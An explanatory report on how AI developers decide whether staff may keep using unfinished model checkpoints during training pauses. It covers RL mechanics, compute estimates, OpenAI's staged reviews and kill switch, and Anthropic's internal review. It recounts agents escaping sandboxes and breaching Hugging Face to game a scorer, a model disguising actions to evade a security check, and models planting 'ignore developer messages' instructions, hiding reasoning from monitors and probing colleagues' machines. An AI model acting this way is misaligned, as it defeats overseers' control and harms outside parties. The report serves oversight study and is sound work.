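# Using an unfinished AI model inside the company while larger training runs are paused

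## Checkpoints, training, testing, internal use and release

Companies that develop large AI models save copies of a model during training. They test those copies, and their staff often use them for work long before anyone outside the company can use the model. A company that pauses training for safety reasons therefore has to decide what to do with the copies it already has.

Suppose a developer halts its largest training run because the model has misbehaved in a way nobody expected. Several hundred of the company's engineers are still using a copy from the week before to write and check code. The case for letting them continue is that ordinary use will not make the copy more capable, and the engineers may want its help in repairing the safeguards that failed. But the copy is only a week of training behind the model that misbehaved, so it may well have the same faults, and it works on the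 company's real systems.

OpenAI had to make decisions of this kind in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts (work on its most capable models) after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what a running model can reach. Readers can't tell from such a headline the scope of the pause, meaning which activities, models and tools it stops and which it leaves running. These activities overlap more than the words "training" and "use" suggest.

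### What a checkpoint is

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. A program combines them with input text to compute the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training changes the weights, while inference means running the model to produce output without changing them. A training run is a planned stretch of training, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. The developer can run a checkpoint, test it or train it further. Checkpoints also let a run resume after a hardware crash.

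*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of the process. It describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published all the intermediate checkpoints along with the final models. Pretraining the larger version, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 44 days and covered 5.5 trillion tokens. In this long first stage, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Shorter stages on selected material and on long documents followed, and then about nine days of post-training, in which the model learned from worked examples, from pairs of better and worse answers, and through reinforcement learning.

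Each stage starts from a checkpoint saved in the previous stage, and several runs can start from the same checkpoint. The Olmo team ran one middle stage twice in parallel and merged the results. Later it ran the reinforcement learning for longer and got a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think. So "the model" in a company's announcement may refer to any of several related checkpoints.

"Unfinished" is an equally vague term, and can refer to a partly trained checkpoint. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) studied checkpoints saved while pretraining a small model with one billion parameters. These checkpoints could not consistently follow question-and-answer instructions, so each prompt included eight worked examples. After 4 billion of the planned 50 billion training tokens, the model solved about 2% of a set of grade-school maths problems on the first try. Reinforcement learning from that checkpoint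 raised the figure to about 18% in the best of four attempts, but some attempts at this early stage brought no improvement.

In other cases the model has the ability, but its safety training is incomplete. Before the release of GPT-4, outside security experts tested how well it could help with hacking. OpenAI (2023) said in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that it then used their findings to train the model to refuse such malicious requests. The model they tested was capable but not yet fully aligned, meaning that it did not yet reliably behave as its developer intended.

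A model can also stay unreleased when it is finished or nearly finished. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. During a pause, the hard decisions are about copies that already work well, because few engineers would mind losing access to a half-trained one.

### One step of reinforcement learning

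Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the weights change to favour what scored well. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, in *INTELLECT-3*, describe the machinery in some detail for a model built by the company Prime Intellect. One step goes roughly like this:

1. **The model attempts tasks.** A coordinating program sends tasks to a pool of inference servers, which run the current weights. One complete attempt at a task, including any tools the model uses, is a rollout. In a coding task the model may read files, write a change, run the tests and try again over many turns, with the code executing in a sandbox.
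2. **A grader scores the attempts.** For a maths problem it can compare the final answer with the known one, and for code it can run tests. What matters is how an attempt did relative to others at the same task. Say two attempts out of eight succeed, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so in the simplest scheme each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every value is zero and there is nothing to learn. Prime Intellect's system discards such attempts.
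3. **The weights change.** A separate group of chips, the trainer, computes how to shift the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In simplified notation θ₁ = θ₀ − g₀, where θ₀ stands for the old weights, g₀ for the computed adjustment and θ₁ for the new weights.
4. **The new weights go back to the inference servers**, and the cycle starts again. At intervals the system also writes the weights to disk, which makes a new checkpoint.

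In Prime Intellect's system, the inference servers keep producing attempts with the old weights while the trainer computes new ones, and a long attempt can start with one set of weights and finish with another.

The first of these operations is inference, so RL includes something that a pause on training might seem to leave aside. If the sandbox has a gap, a model can act on the outside world while its developer is still training it. This happened on September 20, 2026, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model got out through a gap in DNS filtering, which limits the internet names a machine may look up.

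Freezing the weights and stopping the model from acting are separate decisions. A developer that switches off only the trainer freezes the weights, but the inference servers can still run the last set they received, either for more attempts at the same tasks or for use by the company's engineers.

### The arithmetic of training and inference

As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, and inference takes about 2 × parameters operations per token. Inference has a factor of 2 because passing a token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training has a factor of 6 because it adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about 4 more operations per parameter for each token.

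An example from the European Commission's guidelines fits the training rule. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the example model has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² operations to train on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives the same figure.

For the larger Olmo 3 model the sums are:

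- Pretraining: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Inference: 2 × (32 × 10⁹) = 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, or 6.4 × 10¹⁴ for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

Pretraining therefore took about as much computation as generating 1.65 billion long answers. In general, the computation used to train a model on a given number of tokens would be enough to run it on three times as many. In practice the number is lower, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. Still, a company that pauses a large run and lets its staff use the idle chips can run the existing checkpoint on a very large scale.

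The rules are approximate. They leave out some of the extra computation that long inputs require, and in models that use only part of their weights for each token, only that part counts. INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters but uses 12 billion at a time, so it needs fewer operations per token than the 32-billion-parameter Olmo. A raw count of operations also doesn't reflect better algorithms. Effective compute, the training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, is meant to correct for that when people compare training efforts.

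In RL, generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes 6, so rollouts should account for only a quarter of the operations if the trainer uses each token once. But Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that generating rollouts took 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to the reasoning version of the larger Olmo 3 model. The trainer's chips sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts.

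Generating attempts uses so much of the energy largely because a model writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it, whereas the trainer can process a finished attempt in one go. The attempts are also long, averaging over 10,000 tokens for Olmo. A system that discards uninformative attempts also uses energy to generate text it never trains on. The 87% is a share of energy, not of operations, and Olmo 3 is small next to the models that companies paused in 2026. For someone deciding what to switch off, though, energy and chip time are more useful measures than operations. This RL hardware mostly ran the model, and Morrison and colleagues call that part of the system "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment".

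### Five activities compared

Evaluation means running a model on set tasks to measure what it can do or how it behaves. Internal deployment means the developer's staff or systems use a model for practical work. Release means making a model available to people outside the developer, whether a few customers or everyone.

| Activity | Do the weights change? | Can the model act outside a sandbox? | Who has access? |
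|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | No; it predicts stored text and uses no tools | The training team |
| RL | Yes, after each batch of graded attempts | It should not, but it uses tools and models have got out | The training team |
| Evaluation | No | Usually it should not, but models have got out | Research and safety staff, sometimes outside testers |
| Internal deployment | No | Often yes, by design | Some or all employees, and the company's own automated systems |
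| Release | No | Often yes, through users' own tools and accounts | Anything from a short list of customers to the general public |

Evaluation, internal deployment and release are not equally safe to continue during a pause, even though they have the same effect on the weights. They differ in what the third column lists. An evaluation normally gives the model invented tasks in a closed environment, while internal deployment gives it real work on real systems.

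Closed environments have not always contained the models, however. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, summarises July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during evaluations. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet. Models in training still get browsers and coding tools, but they browse a stored copy of web material, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Models that OpenAI had set to attack this new system still found ways out of the virtual machines that isolated them, and the company says it has fixed those flaws.

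Internal deployment can also reveal faults that evaluation misses. OpenAI had been using a model internally on long, open-ended tasks, including mathematics, and paused that use over safety and alignment failures. When limited access resumed in July, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that monitored internal use had revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. Both sides of the argument over internal use can cite this case, because the company discovered the fault through internal use, but only after staff had already been working with the faulty model.

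The last column is a simplification, since outsiders may see a model well before release. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, early access to GPT-4 so that it could test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources (the early versions could not do so effectively). A release can also be very small. OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of organisations whose identities it had shared with the US government, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. An internal deployment open to a whole workforce could easily reach more people than that.

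### The Deployment Safety Board

Writers on AI policy often reduce the five activities to two, development and deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses this division to discuss safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a given activity is safe enough under stated conditions. It defines development as designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it. Deployment means releasing the system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and includes internal deployment. By these definitions, the engineers in the opening example are deploying the model, and the halted run was development.

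The joint Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI and Microsoft had by October 2023 was an early example of a similar distinction. It had to approve any decision by either company to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards). OpenAI stated that the board dealt with deployment decisions, not earlier ones such as whether to train a model of a given scale. GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed. Such a board would have had no say over the Monday halt. It is unclear whether it would have had a say over the engineers' use of the model, because OpenAI's statement does not define deployment.

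The board was sometimes bypassed even on decisions within its remit. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* cites an investigation by The New Yorker, according to which Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in court about what appears to be the same episode. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that she described "ChatGPT test versions" released in India through the Microsoft partnership without initial safety or board approval. In The New Yorker's account, Microsoft was mainly to blame, while Campbell took the episode as a sign that OpenAI was not following its own safety processes.

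OpenAI's later policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, now covers development as well as deployment. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it.

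## How developers decide who may use an unfinished model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model the company placed at the Critical threshold, because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards for the company's own use of Astra too. OpenAI's documents on Astra and a general policy post from November 18 describe how a checkpoint gets from the training cluster to employees.

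### Three stages with a review between them

OpenAI divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. A checkpoint that has just finished an RL run is in the research stage. Staff can train, test and use it, but only in closed environments cut off from the live internet. OpenAI relies on containment at this stage because it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned.

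After the review, the model is deployed internally. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that employees can then give it access to more of the internet, the workplace chat program Slack, and OpenAI's code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that this raises the risk. From this point, the company relies more on alignment, along with system-level protections and real-time monitoring. It watches in particular for models that bypass safety restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised places.

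OpenAI probably can't avoid relying on the model's alignment when it uses the model internally. A coding agent that can't open the company's code is no use to its engineers, so it needs access that the sandbox withheld. Reviewers must predict how the model will behave on real systems mostly from how it behaves on simulated ones.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
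|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, and automated training and testing jobs | Tools inside closed environments, with no live internet | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, with an initial restricted period for Astra | More of the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Users' own files, tools and accounts | Alignment and system-level controls, plus monitoring of all tool use for Astra |

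By these definitions, a pause on internal deployment alone would still let a researcher run the checkpoint inside the sandbox.

Under OpenAI's policy, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a deployment needs. OpenAI's leadership has the final say on whether to approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In its November post, OpenAI is vaguer about the reviews between stages. It says only that the advisory group "may" review OpenAI's determinations and does not specify who settles the rest.

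### The safeguards on Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened control over which staff could open them. Without the key, someone who copies an encrypted file can't run the model, and an employee can't load it on an unmonitored machine. Encryption doesn't restrain a copy that an authorised person is already running, because the servers have to decrypt the weights to use them.

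Employees with authorised access can also cause harm, deliberately or by accident. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that researchers often run evaluations on "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the guardrails of the public one. A malicious employee could use one to mount a cyberattack, or pass the weights to a foreign government. In July, agents accidentally got out of an OpenAI hacking evaluation and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and on a more capable unreleased model, both without guardrails. So it matters which version an employee can use, as well as which employees have access. OpenAI's account of Astra's internal deployment doesn't set out separate rules for helpful-only copies.

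OpenAI also monitors full trajectories, the complete records of what a model did in each rollout, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). Business Today reports that probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the whole record and decide whether to call a person. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system covers all inference with Astra, and all training and evaluation with tools for models at Sol's level or above. It uses about 20% as much computation as the inference it monitors, so a job using 1,000 chips would need roughly 200 more.

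OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the engineers knew what kind of attack they were looking for, so the September escape through the DNS gap was a fairer test. The system flagged that escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

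An Astra model must pass an alignment evaluation, which OpenAI calls "blocking", before employees can use it. Its use is then restricted for a period before it becomes widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

These rules also applied to work that had already started. In August OpenAI reported that some Astra training and evaluations met its strictest security requirements, while a significant number of jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to stricter environments. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. This order is sensible for a developer that wants a model's help in repairing its safeguards, provided the work waits for the new environment.

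The card's account of internal deployment omits most of what an outsider would need to judge the review. OpenAI does not give a pass mark for the alignment evaluation, or say how long the restricted period lasted, how many employees took part in it, or when staff first got access to Astra.

### Stopping a model that is already running

A model can pass its review and still misbehave later, so the developer needs a way to withdraw it. In September OpenAI found that its method was too slow. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a reviewer acknowledged an alert about an escaped model, but the run kept going, although OpenAI had expected it to stop automatically. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand around two and a half hours later.

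On November 9 OpenAI announced a system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job gets an identification number, which it must send with each request for output from a model. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, then checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. To stop a job, a researcher or a monitoring system withdraws its permission through Control Room, and the engine rejects further requests. If Control Room breaks down, the engine rejects every request. A job in which a model uses tools also needs an approved safety case before it can run.

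OpenAI put the control in the inference engine because research code changes constantly and varies between teams. A stop button in each program would depend on every team building it correctly. All the programs use the inference engine, and the model can't continue without it.

The stop takes up to 35 seconds from when Control Room receives the instruction, because the engines briefly store recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. In September, detection and the first human response together took about 18 minutes, and the decision took far longer. With Control Room, nobody would have had to find the right process and kill it by hand, but a hesitant reviewer could still have let the run continue.

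CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying program may keep running after it loses access to the model. A script that the model has already written and launched could presumably also continue. OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, or figures on how often it has used the system and how often the alarm was false.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure. The company has separate controls for taking down models it serves to customers. An engineer's coding agent falls somewhere between the two, and it's unclear from Raj's account which control applies. A company that wanted to stop internal use quickly would need to know beforehand which control to use.

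### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Several months earlier, Anthropic had for the first time set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before opening an early version of a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to widespread internal use. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested very strong general capabilities, and the company wanted assurance that the model wouldn't damage internal infrastructure. The model passed, and staff got access on February 24, 2026.

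Anthropic published the system card on April 7, six weeks later. It withheld the model from general release and gave it to a small number of partners for defensive security work, because outsiders could have used its hacking abilities for attacks. Employees were using it widely at the time. Restricting release while allowing wide internal use isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the release decision dealt mainly with what malicious users might do, while the 24-hour review dealt with what the model might do on its own.

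In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic reports that it often gave Mythos more freedom and less human attention than earlier models because it had come to regard Mythos as very reliable. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in a few cases an earlier version seemed to hide that it had done so. Anthropic's risk report similarly describes the model as apparently the company's best-aligned release to date, but one that sometimes took concerning actions.

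The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only later in monitored internal use. Long tasks with network access were hard to test in advance. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, so employees were exposed to faults that Anthropic had reduced by the time partners received the model.

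If a model does something destructive once in 10,000 tasks, reviewers who run 1,000 representative tasks have about a 10% chance of seeing it. If staff then give the model 50,000 tasks, the chance that it happens at least once is over 99%. A day of review can find common faults, and careful testers can look for rare ones where they are most likely, but some will appear only in use. The restrictions on the model's tools in the first weeks after a review therefore matter at least as much as the review.

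Outsiders can't work out from the card what the reviewers knew on February 24, because staff began with an earlier snapshot of the model and the published evaluations are of the final one, unless Anthropic stated otherwise.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic had an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that it didn't plan to release. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A review that happens only before release would never cover a model that isn't released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on its review process before internal deployment, and also covers measures that apply afterwards, such as sandboxes, classifiers that block certain actions, and reviews of proposed code changes.

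Researchers at METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, checked the report's argument about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions. They therefore checked Anthropic's reasoning but could not inspect the models or the monitoring themselves.

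A reviewer might also approve a model on the assumption that certain protections will be in place, and an employee might then start it without them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, Anthropic said it was still building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It had extended its offline monitoring, which examines records after the event, to most other internal use of frontier models as agents.

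### Two tests of Astra

A review before internal use depends on good tests, and two tests of Astra gave conflicting results. OpenAI ran the first and described it in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company built "honeypots", tempting targets that reveal whether a model will misbehave, from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Testers told the model to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, and watched whether it would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it hadn't just given up.

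The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got nearly the opposite result. The Next Web reported in September that the institute had run a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that the real target depends on.

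OpenAI and the institute tested different situations, which may explain why their results conflict. OpenAI built its honeypots around a failure it already knew about, in which a model attacks the system around a test to get a better score. The institute found attacks of another kind, and a model may have learned to avoid one kind without learning to avoid the other. The absence of safeguards doesn't explain the conflict, because the safeguards in OpenAI's test recorded what the model did but didn't intervene.

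The two tests also counted different things. OpenAI counted attempts, while the institute's figures are for completed attacks. If *a* is the share of runs in which a model attempts an attack and *s* is the share of those attempts that succeed, then

completed attacks = *a* × *s*.

If both models had attempted an attack in 40% of the institute's runs, Astra would reach 29.2% by succeeding in 73% of its attempts, and Sol would reach 6.3% by succeeding in about 16%. Astra's greater skill could therefore explain the whole gap, so the result doesn't prove that Astra is more inclined to attack than Sol.

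But skill alone can't explain Astra's figure. A model can't complete an attack without attempting one, so Astra must have attempted one in at least 29.2% of the runs. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's figure of zero doesn't describe how Astra behaves in general. It is weaker evidence of how often Astra would attack something when an engineer uses it at work, where the tasks are different and monitoring is on.

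The zero is also hard to interpret because OpenAI's written account of the test omits the number of trials. As a rule of thumb, if a behaviour doesn't occur in *n* independent tests, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). This upper limit is 3% after 100 tests and 0.3% after 1,000. Even a rate of 0.3% would mean about 160 attempts in 54,000 similar tasks.

On September 9 OpenAI amended the system card to clarify how the honeypot test relates to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Models can also behave better because they recognise a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. This could have lowered the figures in either experiment, and not necessarily by the same amount.

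The two tests may also have used different versions of Astra. The institute tested it before release, and later training could have improved it. That would reassure customers, but employees use pre-release versions, so the institute's result may be more relevant to a decision about internal use. OpenAI's test gives the company a reason to think it has corrected one particular fault, and perhaps to let a few people start using the model under restrictions. The institute's result is a good reason to require a person's approval before an Astra agent publishes software or changes shared code.

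OpenAI's third piece of evidence is closer to office work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But the system card reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra also sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. If the flags depended on what Astra wrote in its reasoning, some of the drop could come from behaviour that the monitors missed. OpenAI stresses that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade.

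On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Apollo Research. According to the plan thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team will examine whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use, and whether the monitors would have detected the reasoning behind such an attempt.

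## What can go wrong when an existing checkpoint is run

A developer that has just paused a training run can reasonably argue for continuing to use the last checkpoint. The checkpoint's weights are fixed, and the developer has already tested it and can withdraw it if it misbehaves.

Some evidence supports this view. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* reports that by March 2026 an OpenAI monitoring system had reviewed tens of millions of sessions by the company's own coding agents. No session triggered the most severe alert. About 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many of them during exercises in which staff tried to provoke bad behaviour. If the total was 20 million, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions. However, these are OpenAI's own figures, reported second-hand, and they include only what the monitor caught.

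By September, more problems were known. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails during internal testing. Most were not known to have caused tangible harm, so the typical incident is probably minor, and most of the risk comes from a few serious ones.

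A checkpoint can cause harm in four ways even if its weights never change. The model can take an action that nobody authorised, an insider can misuse it, someone can steal the weights, or the model can quietly damage the developer's own research and code. The argument for continued use is mainly about unauthorised action by the model, and the incidents of 2026 tested each part of that argument.

### The Hugging Face breach

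A model's abilities depend on its tools, running time and number of copies, as well as its weights. The clearest example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company tested its models' hacking ability with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents escaped containment, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face's. The paper attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release.

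*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from July 8, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and by July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. The investigators, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI models, spent a total of six days investigating on OpenAI's premises.

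Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer instead of solving the tasks, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

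The number of copies mattered because the agents shared what they found. Together they reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the result would help the others.

Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If 1,000 agents work separately, the chance that at least one gets out is about 63%, and on average one does. If that agent can tell the others how it got out, all 1,000 can escape. The weights are the same whether or not the agents can communicate, and a test of a single agent would almost certainly not reveal that escape is possible.

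OpenAI found that agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning were responsible for most of the incident, and that some tried riskier strategies the longer they worked. Afterwards, the company built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure during this evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software.

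That result suggests that a developer can make a checkpoint much safer without retraining it, which favours continued use. But it means that a statement such as "we have tested this model and it is safe" is incomplete unless the developer specifies the conditions.

A model can also affect its own later behaviour without changing its weights. During a long task, it writes summaries of its work, and a fresh instance continues from them. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes an unreleased model from the Astra family that added stray instructions to 27 such summaries. One instruction was for the next instance to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI took about three weeks to discover the behaviour, which it called extremely rare.

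OpenAI had warnings before the July attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent communicating with others and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not learn of the significance of this. The security team repaired the affected system and evaluations resumed, but by July 8 the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, eight days after the attack began and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

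Some of the agents refused to join the attack, and a few argued against particular tactics, but none alerted a person. The investigators searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that briefly considered doing so, as the newsletter Platformer noted. A developer that runs many copies of a model shouldn't count on some of them to report the others.

OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning in many large training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in this evaluation. The checkpoint therefore had less supervision than an ordinary coding agent, even though OpenAI was testing its hacking. In a later replay, the expanded monitoring caught the attack with more than 30 hours to spare. ANI's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company's view that responders could have stopped the activity "well before our models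 were able to access external services".

That seems plausible. Even the two and a half hours that OpenAI took to stop a run in September would have fitted easily into 30 hours. But the agents in the recording couldn't react to the new monitor, as live agents might. And OpenAI's problem in May was that people saw the behaviour and didn't act on it. Since August, OpenAI has expected responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If responders follow this rule, it may matter more than the faster alert.

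### OpenAI's long-horizon model

Tests can miss a checkpoint's faults, which weakens the developer's second argument, that it has tested the checkpoint. OpenAI had tested the model it withdrew from internal use in 2026, and the tests missed the faults that led to the withdrawal.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes what happened when the company allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. In May, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry.

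In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It found a way past the sandbox, which earlier models had given up on doing, and posted its work publicly. Finding the way out took an hour, so a ten-minute test would have missed the weakness in the sandbox.

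In another case, the model tried to get hold of other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security check blocked its first attempt, so it disguised what it was doing until the check no longer recognised it. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was getting round the check. According to OpenAI, each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

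OpenAI paused internal access and made several changes:

- It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model further. OpenAI had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long rollouts, and training on this kept the model within its instructions for longer.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory, and can pause a session and alert the user. The user can resume the work if the alarm was false.
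- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one, the model unnecessarily started a second coding session with its safety prompts turned off. In another, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some belonging to other employees. It also tried to kill every process it had permission to stop on one machine, and failed only because the command timed out.

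OpenAI restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is probably the best public example of a company handling a problem with internal use well. Few people had access, OpenAI monitored the model, and it withdrew the model even though its researchers valued it. But OpenAI gave no figures for how often the model misbehaved, before or after the changes. The model's attempt to enter colleagues' machines is also hard to dismiss as trivial, since it had no reason to access them.

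The blogger thezvi gave OpenAI credit for the pause but doubted its fix. In his view, a developer that keeps patching the latest problem leaves the underlying one in place, and it will eventually surface in a worse form. OpenAI could reply that training the model to remember its instructions addressed an underlying cause. But forgetting instructions doesn't obviously explain the case in which the model disguised its actions to get past a check, because the model knew about the check and wrote about evading it.

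The further training gave staff back a model with different weights from the checkpoint they had lost, so the checkpoint's behaviour before the pause was only a rough guide to the new version's behaviour afterwards. A strict freeze on all training would have ruled out further training as part of the repair and left OpenAI with monitoring, tighter restrictions or withdrawal.

Longer and more realistic tests should catch more faults of this kind, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that no developer can test a model in every situation. Evaluation awareness also doesn't always make a model look better behaved. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how someone would judge them respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The gap may be partly due to what a model thinks the test is measuring. For example, a model that thinks it is in a hacking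 contest might treat a warning as part of the puzzle.

Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Tests may therefore be more reliable for choosing which of two checkpoints to leave running than for estimating how often either will misbehave.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed its model's GitHub post, but other contestants had already read it. OpenAI reports that six successive record entries cite the post, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that Prime Intellect was running on the same contest. The harm was slight because the post contained a method for training small models, but a rival company's model had picked up unpublished research that OpenAI couldn't take back.

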